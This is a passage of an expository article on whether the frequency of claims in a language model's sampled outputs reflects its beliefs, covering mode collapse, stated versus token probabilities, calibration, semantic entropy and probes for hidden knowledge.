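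Under the reward formula, if a model wrote such stories 3.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, a reward advantage of a little over 5β would be enough to raise the share to 88%. Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure rewards, but they found that the words became more common in later stages of the data, from 3.0% of stories in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and so leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. Whatever the cause, the frequency of lighthouses in the output is a poor guide to their frequency in the training data, and an even poorer guide to what the model believes about lighthouses.

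A collapsed model may also have learned much more than its usual output shows. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 30.7% to 49.8% of all rhymes, depending on the model. The figure was 11.9% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems, though the collections differ so much in size and content that the comparison is only approximate.

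Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, and the best rhymed 6,929. Someone who read a hundred poems might conclude that the model knew only a few stock rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton at first doubted whether the models could rhyme at all. The rare rhymes showed up only because the sample was very large, so an idea's absence from a few hundred generations is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

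### What models write with little or no guidance

Researchers can try to avoid these habits by giving the model almost no instructions. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 samples from 16 models using openings such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks. They also left out the chat template, the hidden markers that normally separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. With the template, the models often produced only a question about what the user wanted. Yun, An and colleagues also found, in *The Price of Format*, that templates make responses more alike, even at high temperatures.

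Without the template, the models covered a wide range of subjects, but the most common subjects differed between families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%, while Meta's Llama models wrote literary text most often, in 9.1%. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of samples, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse on legal tests. How often a model brings up a subject without instructions is therefore a poor guide to how much it knows about it.

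More guidance doesn't restore the variety of human text either. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had models continue Wikipedia articles from the first 256 words and news articles from the first 180, and answer questions from a forum for simple explanations. They compared the results with the human originals on reading level and four measures of grammatical complexity. The main Llama models' texts had a narrower spread than the human texts in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In 12 comparisons, the human texts had a long tail of unusually complex cases, and the models' texts had a shorter tail in 9 of those.

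The averages also shifted, in ways that varied by genre. The regenerated encyclopedia and news articles were mostly more complex than the originals, while the forum answers were mostly as simple or simpler. Ju and colleagues suggest that the models overshoot, producing a more extreme version of each genre. The Llama models' news articles also contained more quotations from famous people than the originals did.

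These are measures of grammar and style, so they don't show that models exaggerate the facts typical of a genre. If they do, a model would write about delays even more often than newspapers do, and a correction based on newspaper archives would be too small. The study also didn't compare base models with post-trained ones, so it can't show how much of the narrowing comes from post-training.

### Means, variances and rare claims

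Suppose each report gives the length of the delay in months, and post-training squares the probability of each length. The effect depends on the shape of the original distribution. The table compares a symmetrical bell curve with an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and rare long ones raise the average.

| Distribution of delays | Mean | Standard deviation | Delays over 24 months |
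|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, before | 12 months | 6 months | 2.3% |
| Bell curve, after | 12 months | 4.2 months | 0.2% |
| Long tail, before | 12 months | 12 months | 13.5% |
| Long tail, after | 6 months | 6 months | 1.8% |

The variance halves for the bell curve and falls by three quarters for the long tail. The mean stays the same only if the distribution is symmetrical, which is rare for delays on large projects. A reward for upbeat reports would shift the mean whether or not the distribution is symmetrical. Rare claims show the largest proportional drop in frequency, and they are often what a planner most wants to know about. In the earlier table of storylines, the flooded tunnel would appear in about 9 of 1,000 reports instead of about 50.

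Readers can't detect any of this from the usual margin of error. When β is 0.25, the share of late openings falls from 70% to 4%, and the margin for 1,000 reports shrinks from about three percentage points to about one, so the estimate becomes more precise even though it is further from the base model's share.

The change may not show up in a measure of diversity either. Skobelev and colleagues use the collision probability, the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. For reports coded as late or on time, it is 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) whether 70% or 30% of them are late. Post-training could therefore reverse the majority without changing the score.

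Collapse is not inevitable either. Skobelev and colleagues divide the collision probability of a model's responses by that of human responses, so a ratio above 1 means that the model's answers repeat more often than people's. On questions from three large surveys, three of their four small models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' answers were more varied than those of human programmers. Further training on human answers brought the ratios closer to 1. This training is useful for simulating a population whose answers are available, but it can't correct the railway sample because there are no human reports from the future to train on.

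### When repetition reflects knowledge

Low variety in a sample doesn't prove that its content is empty. A model that answers "Paris" all 1,000 times it is asked for the capital of France repeats itself because it has learned the answer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu in which post-trained models' repeated answers all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That agreement may come from mode collapse, justified confidence or both, and the percentages alone can't show how much comes from each.

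Models can be just as consistent when there is nothing to know. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with four empty options. A model with no reason to prefer any of them should choose each about a quarter of the time, but most of the models favoured option C.

A moderately confident model can also produce nearly unanimous samples if it acts on a threshold, as Smolin and Wilder's stronger models nearly did. If the railway opens late in 990 of 1,000 reports, the model may be nearly certain of the delay, lean slightly toward it, or have no view about the line but a strong habit of writing about delays.

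Some evidence suggests that post-training changes what models write more than how they judge text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable writing when they acted as judges. The result concerns preferences about style, not credences about railways, but it makes it plausible that a model could keep its old view of the line while its reports converge on one story. A direct question might then still recover a credence that the reports no longer show.

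## Do models generate claims in proportion to the probabilities they can state?

A researcher who suspects that news conventions produced the 70% could ask the model how likely the line is to open late. If the model answers 40%, the researcher has to decide what each number measures.

### Three readings of one question

There are at least three ways to get a probability out of a model. A stated probability is a number that the model writes when asked for it. A token probability is the probability that the network gives to a particular answer, such as "late", as the next token. The third reading is how often a claim appears across many generations. For the railway, the results might look like this:

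| Reading | Prompt | Result for "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | How likely is the line to open late? | 40% |
| Token probability | Will the line open late or on time? Answer in one word. | 5% |
| Frequency in generations | Write a news report about the opening. (1,000 runs) | 70% |

A model with a credence of 0.4 in a late opening could produce all three numbers. It writes 40% when the prompt asks for a number. When it has to pick one answer, it nearly always picks the likelier one, much as Smolin and Wilder's stronger models did when they made decisions. Its news reports overrepresent late openings relative to punctual ones by the factor of 3.5 from the earlier example, which raises 40% to 70%.

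For one-word answers sampled at temperature 1, how often an answer appears matches its token probability, apart from chance. In longer texts the two can differ, because each token depends on the ones before it. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, gave eight models a target distribution, such as 70% for the number 2 and 10% each for 1, 3 and 4, and asked for a list of hundreds of numbers. At each step, DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly all its probability to one number, yet its lists missed the target by only about eight percentage points per number. Mistral Small, which spread its probability over several numbers at every step, came roughly as close. A number that makes up a tenth of the list could therefore have a token probability close to 100% at a single step.

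A stated probability is also sampled text, so it has its own token probability. If the network gives "40" a probability of 0.9, the 0.9 describes how consistently the model would give that answer, while the 40 is the probability it states for the claim about the railway.

### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models, now several generations old, to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or Black Americans answer multiple-choice survey questions about politics, national values and books. They compared the distributions the models expressed as written percentages, as a sequence of 30 simulated answers, and through the token probabilities of the answer letters.

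The error measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If people split 70/30 and the model's answer is 100/0, the distance is 0.3.

| Model | Written percentages | 30 simulated answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
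| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |

A uniform guess across the options scored 0.363, and the token probabilities did worse than that for all three models where they were available.

Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as the error of the simulated answers divided by the error of the written percentages, minus one. The gap is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or 21%, for GPT-4 and 44% for Claude Opus. Part of the gap comes from chance, because even 30 perfect draws from the human distribution would miss that distribution by 0.115 on average. If this sampling error is unrelated to the model's own error and their squares add, perfect sampling from GPT-4's written percentages would give an error of about 0.26. Chance would then explain about half of GPT-4's gap but less than a third of Claude's.

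The very poor token probabilities don't show that the models lacked the information. In a simpler test, the prompt stated how often a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The token probabilities were still far from the stated rate, while the written percentages and the sequences were close to it. Adjusting the temperature also reduced the error in GPT-4's token probabilities for the surveys from 0.550 to 0.273, which suggests that those probabilities were mostly too extreme, but it barely helped Llama 3.

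Later work found a similar gap when researchers sampled each answer in a separate run. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different personas. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for the percentages the model gave in a single request. When they ran each of 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time in 57% of the combinations.

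### When the readings favour different answers

A model's written percentages and its token probabilities often differ in how they rank the options, not only in overall accuracy. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026) calls the written percentages the model's "knowledge distribution" and the token probabilities of the answer letters its "behavior distribution". When three open models simulated respondents to the World Values Survey, the most likely answer differed between the two distributions for 37% of the questions.

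Neither the token probabilities nor the written percentages were clearly better at identifying the answer that people gave most often. On a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for neighbouring options, the token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.81 and the written percentages between 0.77 and 0.81. The written percentages came closer to matching how widely people's answers were spread. On a scale where 0 puts everything on one option and 1 is uniform, the human answers scored 0.77, the written percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

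A flat distribution can easily be mistaken for knowledge. OLMo 3.1, an open model, was trained on almost no Mongolian text, but its written percentages matched Mongolian respondents' answers more closely than those from all but one of 66 countries and regions. Mongolian respondents happened to be split almost evenly across the options, so a flat distribution fitted them well.

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that mixes the two distributions:

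balanced distribution = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × written percentages.

Suppose a survey question has two options, and the token probabilities give the first one 95% while the written percentages give it 40%. With w at 0.2, the mixture gives it 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40%, or 51%, just enough to make it the more likely answer. Liu and colleagues chose w by a procedure that keeps the mixture close to the written percentages and penalizes it whenever its top answer differs from the top answer under the token probabilities.

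The test used six models and three datasets covering US opinion, book preferences and international surveys. The written percentages gave the same most likely answer as the token probabilities for 71.6% of questions, while the mixture did so for 95.6%. However, the mixture was further from the human answers, at a distance of 33.8% compared with 28.8% for the written percentages. Most of the gain in agreement is built into the procedure, so it can't show that 51% is the model's real opinion. The mixture is useful for simulating respondents with a realistic spread of answers and the same most likely answer as the model's usual output.

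Liu and colleagues also use the word "behavior" narrowly. They measured the probability of an answer letter, which determines the output if software always chooses the most likely token. They didn't count claims in longer texts, where a model's most probable answer to a survey question might rarely appear.

### Asking for a random choice

In surveys, a model's sampled answers might be wrong because it doesn't know what people think. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, ruled out this explanation by telling the models which distribution to sample from.

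In one test, the model guards four servers, A to D, and inspects one per request. Its instructions are to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker can't exploit a pattern. Doing this would stop a quarter of attacks, whichever server the attacker chose. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70.0% of the time and B 29.7%, leaving A and D almost unguarded. An attacker who noticed would succeed 99.9% of the time instead of 75%.

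The researchers also asked for random digits, random numbers between 0 and 1, and draws from a bell curve. In goodness-of-fit tests of all four models, the probability that chance alone would produce deviations at least as large as those observed was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With 1,024 calls, such tests can detect even fairly small biases, so the server percentages are better evidence that the biases are large.

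Some of the preferences depended on the order of the options. A model favoured "up" when asked to choose from "left, right, up, down, fire", but favoured "left" and "right" when the list began with "up, down, left, right". A researcher who saw only the first result might have looked for an explanation in the word "up" rather than in the order of the list.

Base models came much closer to the target. When asked for a random digit without reasoning first, the post-trained Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66%, while its base version gave no digit more than 14%. Jang and colleagues found that the average error of OLMo 2 rose with each stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Further pretraining of a Qwen model on code had no such effect. But post-training doesn't make every distribution less accurate. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of a 70/30 target,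 while its base version missed by 0.15.

GPT-4o failed the same kind of test. Jang and colleagues asked it to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it wrote A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it had evidently used the instruction only to pick the likelier option. Raising the temperature wouldn't have helped much. On some targets the scores of the top two tokens differed by 14, which makes the odds e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million to one. Reducing those odds to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2.

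When asked to describe the distribution, GPT-4o correctly wrote 70/30, but the prompt had included those numbers. The survey results are better evidence that models can describe distributions they fail to sample from, because the model had to supply the survey percentages itself.

Gu, De and colleagues tried to restore the randomness by showing the model its earlier choices. Given all of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each digit nearly equally often, though it tended to avoid its most recent choices. Given only the last choice, it alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. Even the full history didn't produce a good bell curve. When this method does work, the choices are no longer independent.

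Giving the model a random number worked better. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, picked the fifth colour. Larger models that received a new random number in each call passed the goodness-of-fit tests, including for the bell curve. They could therefore work out a correct sample, but they couldn't reliably make their own token probabilities match the distribution.

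Models may also favour what they treat as good over what they treat as common. For *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal amount of various things, and then for the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, that number was on the ideal side of the average. But many of the numbers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day, so a habit of writing small numbers could explain much of the pattern. In a more convincing second experiment, the prompt described an invented hobby, "glubbing", and listed how many hours 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but its spontaneous choices shifted toward the hours with better grades. In the railway reports, a preference for punctual trains could have a similar effect.

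All these prompts ask for a random or spontaneous choice. A request for a news report doesn't ask the model to make late openings as common as it considers them probable, so there is even less reason to expect their frequency in its reports to match the probability it gives them.

### Priors inferred from chains of answers

Some researchers try to infer a model's prior, meaning its distribution over a quantity before it sees any evidence, without asking for it. Simulated Gibbs sampling is a method adapted from experiments on people. For a coin, it works like this:

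1. Tell the model that a coin landed heads, say, 7 times in 10 flips, and ask how many heads it expects in 100.
2. If it answers 64, take 0.64 as its estimate of θ, the coin's probability of heads.
3. Have a computer simulate 10 flips of a coin with that θ.
4. Put the new result in a fresh prompt and repeat many times.

Suppose each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, its distribution over θ after seeing the flips. If θ is drawn from the prior and flips are simulated from it, a new θ drawn from the posterior given those flips also follows the prior. A long chain of these steps converges to the prior, so the answers late in the chain are approximately draws from it.

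The method fails if the model gives its best guess instead of a random draw. In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) work out what happens if the model always answers 70 after seeing 7 heads in 10. The number of heads drifts up and down by chance until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays. Because the drift averages zero, a chain that starts at 7 ends in all heads 70% of the time and all tails 30% of the time. A researcher would conclude that the model expects every coin to be completely biased, which is what Zhu and Griffiths had earlier reported for a language model. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior".

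Cui and Yu test for this by varying the starting value, because the false prior depends on it and a true prior shouldn't. GPT-4o mini's results changed with the starting value almost exactly as the best-guess rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B produced similar distributions from every start, and the two Claude models' distributions were centred on a fair coin. When they asked about life expectancy instead, every model passed the test.

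But passing this test doesn't show that the method has recovered a model's prior. GPT-4o ended near all heads from every start, and Cui and Yu attribute this to the model avoiding predictions of zero heads, not to a belief in biased coins. Even a perfectly coherent model can pass and give the wrong prior. Suppose a model considers all values of θ equally likely at first and always reports its average estimate, (heads + 1)/12. Its chains settle into the same distribution from any start, but its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.22 and its prior has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the method would make the model look more certain than it is.

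Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, use token probabilities instead of the chain. They treat the log-odds of each answer as the sum of a prior shared by all prompts, the evidence in the particular prompt, and noise. To test this, they gave small models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet. No shift was more plausible than another, so they counted any consistent preference as the prior, and every model had a different one. They stress that this prior summarizes the model's behaviour and is not an object stored inside it. Because the prior comes from token probabilities, it would also include any sharpening caused by post-training.

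### Could a stated probability be a learned phrase?

Like sampled answers, stated probabilities are text that the model learned to produce, so they may also be a distorted guide to what it believes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports the objection that stated confidence mimics language in the training data rather than reflecting real uncertainty. A model might write "40%" about the railway because articles on large projects often contain that figure. In a milder example, the probabilities written for state names in the Verbalized Sampling experiment matched how often a corpus mentioned each state.

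*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models learn the general structure of human probability words but attach somewhat different numbers to them than people do. Even a model with perfectly calibrated internal probabilities could therefore mislead readers when it puts those probabilities into words. Asking for a number avoids this problem.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models whose stated confidence barely indicates whether an answer is correct. The spread of their token probabilities distinguishes right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The paper calls this a "readout failure" because the information exists inside the model but doesn't reach the text. In the survey experiments, by contrast, stated probabilities were more informative than token probabilities.

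The best evidence against the learned-phrase objection comes from Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and an answer it had produced earlier, then asked how confident it was. The model already represented its confidence at the line break right after the answer, before it reached the request. When the researchers replaced the internal numbers at that point with those from a question where the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. The representation also accounted for much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain.

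Gemma's stated confidence therefore seems to draw on an evaluation of the answer rather than being a stock phrase, but the number may still be inaccurate. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of components in language models that inflate stated confidence, and shows that altering them improves calibration. Both studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers, and a forecast about a railway may come from a different process.

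A model's stated probabilities can also change when it is asked again. Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked models up to 20 times for the probabilities that a traveller would fly to each of 300 US airports (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, October 2026). With Llama 3.3 70B, the five most likely destinations were the same in 36 of 74 pairs of answers, and most of the other pairs overlapped heavily. The unlikely destinations varied more. For a traveller from Indianapolis, one answer gave nonzero probabilities to 19 airports, while 20 answers together gave them to 32. After the first few answers, the differences among the unlikely destinations were more than twice as large as those among the top five.

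A few stated distributions would therefore be enough to learn the model's main expectations, but estimating the probability of a rare outcome, such as a flooded tunnel, would take many more. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2, which makes answers more repeatable, so the stated distributions would probably vary more at temperature 1.

A model that gives the same figure every time may be reciting a learned phrase. A repeatable figure isn't necessarily common knowledge either, since the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of traveller profiles. Huang and colleagues compared stated distributions only with one another, so their results don't show whether a model asked for one destination at a time would choose airports in the proportions it stated.

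### What a mismatch shows

If a model states a 40% chance that the line will open late but writes "late" in 70% of its reports, the two numbers can't both be its credence. The mismatch alone doesn't show which, if either, is right. The credence might be 0.4, with the conventions of news writing raising the rate in the reports. It might be 0.7, with the stated figure copied from the kind of official forecast that plays down delays. It might be 0.55, with both numbers distorted, or the model might have no single credence that holds across formats.

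Neither reading is more reliable in every case. Written percentages did better in the surveys, but token probabilities did better in the small models whose stated confidence failed. For capable models, there is some reason to start with the stated probability, because it predicted the judgments and decisions in Smolin and Wilder's experiments well. But it might be a worse guide to anything else the model writes.

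A match would also not prove that the model believes the number. If it stated 70% and wrote "late" in 70% of its reports, it might be answering the question by recalling how often articles mention delays, and writing the reports by imitating the same articles.

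## When do sampled answers track what a model knows?

Questions with known answers let researchers compare how often a model gives an answer with how often that answer is correct. If the answers that a model gives in 70% of its runs are right about 70% of the time, its output frequencies carry information about the world as well as about how the model writes.

### Counting meanings

A model that knows the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Anyone who counts exact texts will treat these as three answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, count meanings instead:

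1. Sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. For maths problems this only requires comparing the final results, but for other questions a second language model does the grouping.
3. Take the largest group's share as the model's semantic confidence.
4. Check whether that group's answer is right.

Suppose 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin. The semantic confidence is then 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, over thousands of questions, it is right on about 70% of those where its confidence is 70%, about 90% of those where its confidence is 90%, and so on. A single question can't show whether 70% is appropriate, because the answer is either right or wrong.

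### Why predicting text could produce calibration

Pretraining doesn't directly train a model to match its confidence to its accuracy, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a mismatch would make the model worse at predicting text. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could predict the correct answers better by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer until they add up to 60%. This would shorten the code length introduced earlier by about 0.03 bits per question. Pretraining minimizes that length, so a well-trained model should have few easy improvements of this kind left.

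The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type would improve its predictions. It doesn't prove that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments, though this is a plausible assumption.

To make the adjustment, a model must be able to predict how often it will give its most common answer before it writes the first word. Otherwise it can't determine which opening words to make less likely. The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training that maximizes a reward, or when a model reasons in writing first and can't predict which answer it will reach.

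Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families. Two of the datasets contained factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two contained maths problems (GSM8K, at school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level). The results largely matched the predictions:

| | Direct answer | Reasoning first (maths only) |
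|---|---|---|
| Base models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school maths, overconfident on competition maths |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated when they answered directly, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough from run to run.

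One comparison followed Mistral 7B through post-training. The model's calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers but became much worse after DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. We would expect this if DPO sharpens the output distribution without adding knowledge. The damage may be avoidable. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward based on both whether a sampled answer is correct and how consistent it is with the other samples.

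Base models that reason before answering are underconfident for a different reason. On school maths, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual runs made mistakes in their reasoning. Someone who took the share of runs that gave this answer as the model's confidence would think the model much less sure than its accuracy justified.

This is good evidence that sampled frequencies track what base models have learned when they answer short questions directly, but only for the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration across all the answers is too much to expect in general, so a rare answer's 5% share is less well supported as a measure of what the model has learned. They would also expect models to do worse on TruthfulQA, where the questions target common misconceptions.

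### Disagreement as a sign of invention

An earlier method uses the spread of the answers to detect errors. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used for sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

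The method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. It is 1 bit if they split evenly between two meanings and about 3.3 bits if all ten differ.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks. When one question that the model got wrong and one that it got right are picked at random, the wrong one has the higher semantic entropy 79% of the time, on average. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning is higher for the wrong one 69% of the time, and guessing would identify it 50% of the time.

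These were post-trained models, which Nakkiran and colleagues often found to be overconfident. The results are compatible because detecting errors only requires ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. Suppose a model is 99% confident on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 90% confident on questions it gets right 40% of the time. It is badly calibrated, but its confidence still separates the easier questions from the harder ones.

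Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats in every run, because it is zero when all the sampled answers have the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and later tests show that it happens often. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that all the sampled answers had the same meaning in 39% to 99% of hallucinated cases, depending on the dataset.

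Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations when all the sampled answers agree, but not reliably. *From Tokens to Semantics* found that, in such cases, token uncertainty was typically higher for hallucinations on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations had less token uncertainty than the median case without a hallucination.

A repeated error also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), some errors disappear when researchers rephrase the question, while others persist however it is worded. The paper counts knowledge as accessible if any tested condition produces the right answer. This standard is generous because a model that is guessing will probably be right eventually if researchers try enough wordings.

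A model might also give several different wrong answers and still contain information about which answer is right. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief.

### Right answers that never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this possibility. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and calculate

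K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

The score can come from the model's token probabilities or from a probe that reads the model's internal numbers. The researchers call the first kind of score external. If the probe gives a higher K than any external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

In one example, Google's Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

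| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.465 |

There are two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. K is 3/8 for the generation probabilities, which rank three of the pairs correctly, and 1 for the probe, which ranks all eight correctly.

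The full study covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1 from Gemma and two other post-trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

For the 56% of questions where all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, the researchers added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never generated it. Someone who had only the samples would correctly conclude that the model had a near-zero probability of generating the right answer, but they could be badly wrong if they also concluded that the model didn't know it.

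Hidden knowledge also limits what researchers can gain from sampling more answers. Always taking the most probable next token gave the right answer to 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the right answers that were missing from the samples raised it to 32.0%.

### The model's knowledge or the probe's?

Although researchers train the probe, any information it uses about who wrote the books in the test must come from the model. The probe can't have memorized the answers, because Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test. It is also very simple. It computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and converts it into a score, and it worked almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, so it has no way of storing who wrote hundreds of books it has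 never encountered.

It is less clear that the probe detects correctness itself. The right answers the researchers added were real names from a database, whereas some of the model's wrong answers may have been garbled or invented. A probe that detected this difference could sometimes rank the added name first without any information about the question. Researchers could check by adding real but wrong names and counting how often the probe ranks those first. Luck is an unlikely explanation, at least for the questions about spouses, where the models gave roughly 200 different wrong answers per question on average.

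The definition also allows perfect knowledge without confidence, because K depends only on how the answers are ranked. The probe gave its top answer, Volvo Buses, a score of only 0.465. A model with that score as its credence would favour Volvo Buses but would not be confident in it.

Such a probe may also work poorly on questions unlike those it was trained on. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested theirs on the same four types of question. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar classifier on one dataset and applied it to another, its performance fell. That drop counts against the uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. They also require that the model use the belief, and this condition is hard to meet here because the hidden information evidently has little effect on which answers the model generates.

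One of the external scores provides evidence of a gap without using a probe. Gekhman and colleagues showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct and recorded the probability of a "yes" response. This probability ranked the answers better than the generation probabilities did for all three models and all four types of question. In the Volvo example, it ordered five of the eight pairs correctly, while the generation probabilities ordered three. Nafar and colleagues found such token probabilities to be poor numerical estimates, but a ranking only needs them to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Models can therefore recognize some right answers that they rarely or never generate.

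### Doubt as a literary convention

Expressions of doubt, like counts, may give a wrong picture of what a model knows. A model might write "it is not known" because it lacks the answer, but it learned when to use such phrases from its training texts, where they may serve another purpose.

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese. The model had no post-training that could have taught it to admit ignorance. They gave it 92 descriptions of real events, 92 of invented events and 92 of real events with one fictional addition. In one of the mixed descriptions, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and presents the art of flying.

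Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 31 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The model's average perplexity was 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed cases, so its token probabilities separated real history from fiction.

The model's expressions of doubt did not track what it knew. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 8.3% of its responses to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones. In the training texts, officials often write "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident answer, and the model had apparently learned the phrase as part of a polite reply. Chen and colleagues call the difference suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, which aren't independent.

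The perplexity result is statistically much stronger, but it may partly reflect familiar wording rather than knowledge of the events. The phrase "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi", which describes a real general's campaign, occurs 40 times in the corpus, while the phrase for an invented campaign against the Arab Empire never occurs. Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese models. Of the eight models in total, six had lower perplexity for real events than for invented ones, but none expressed more doubt when it lacked knowledge.

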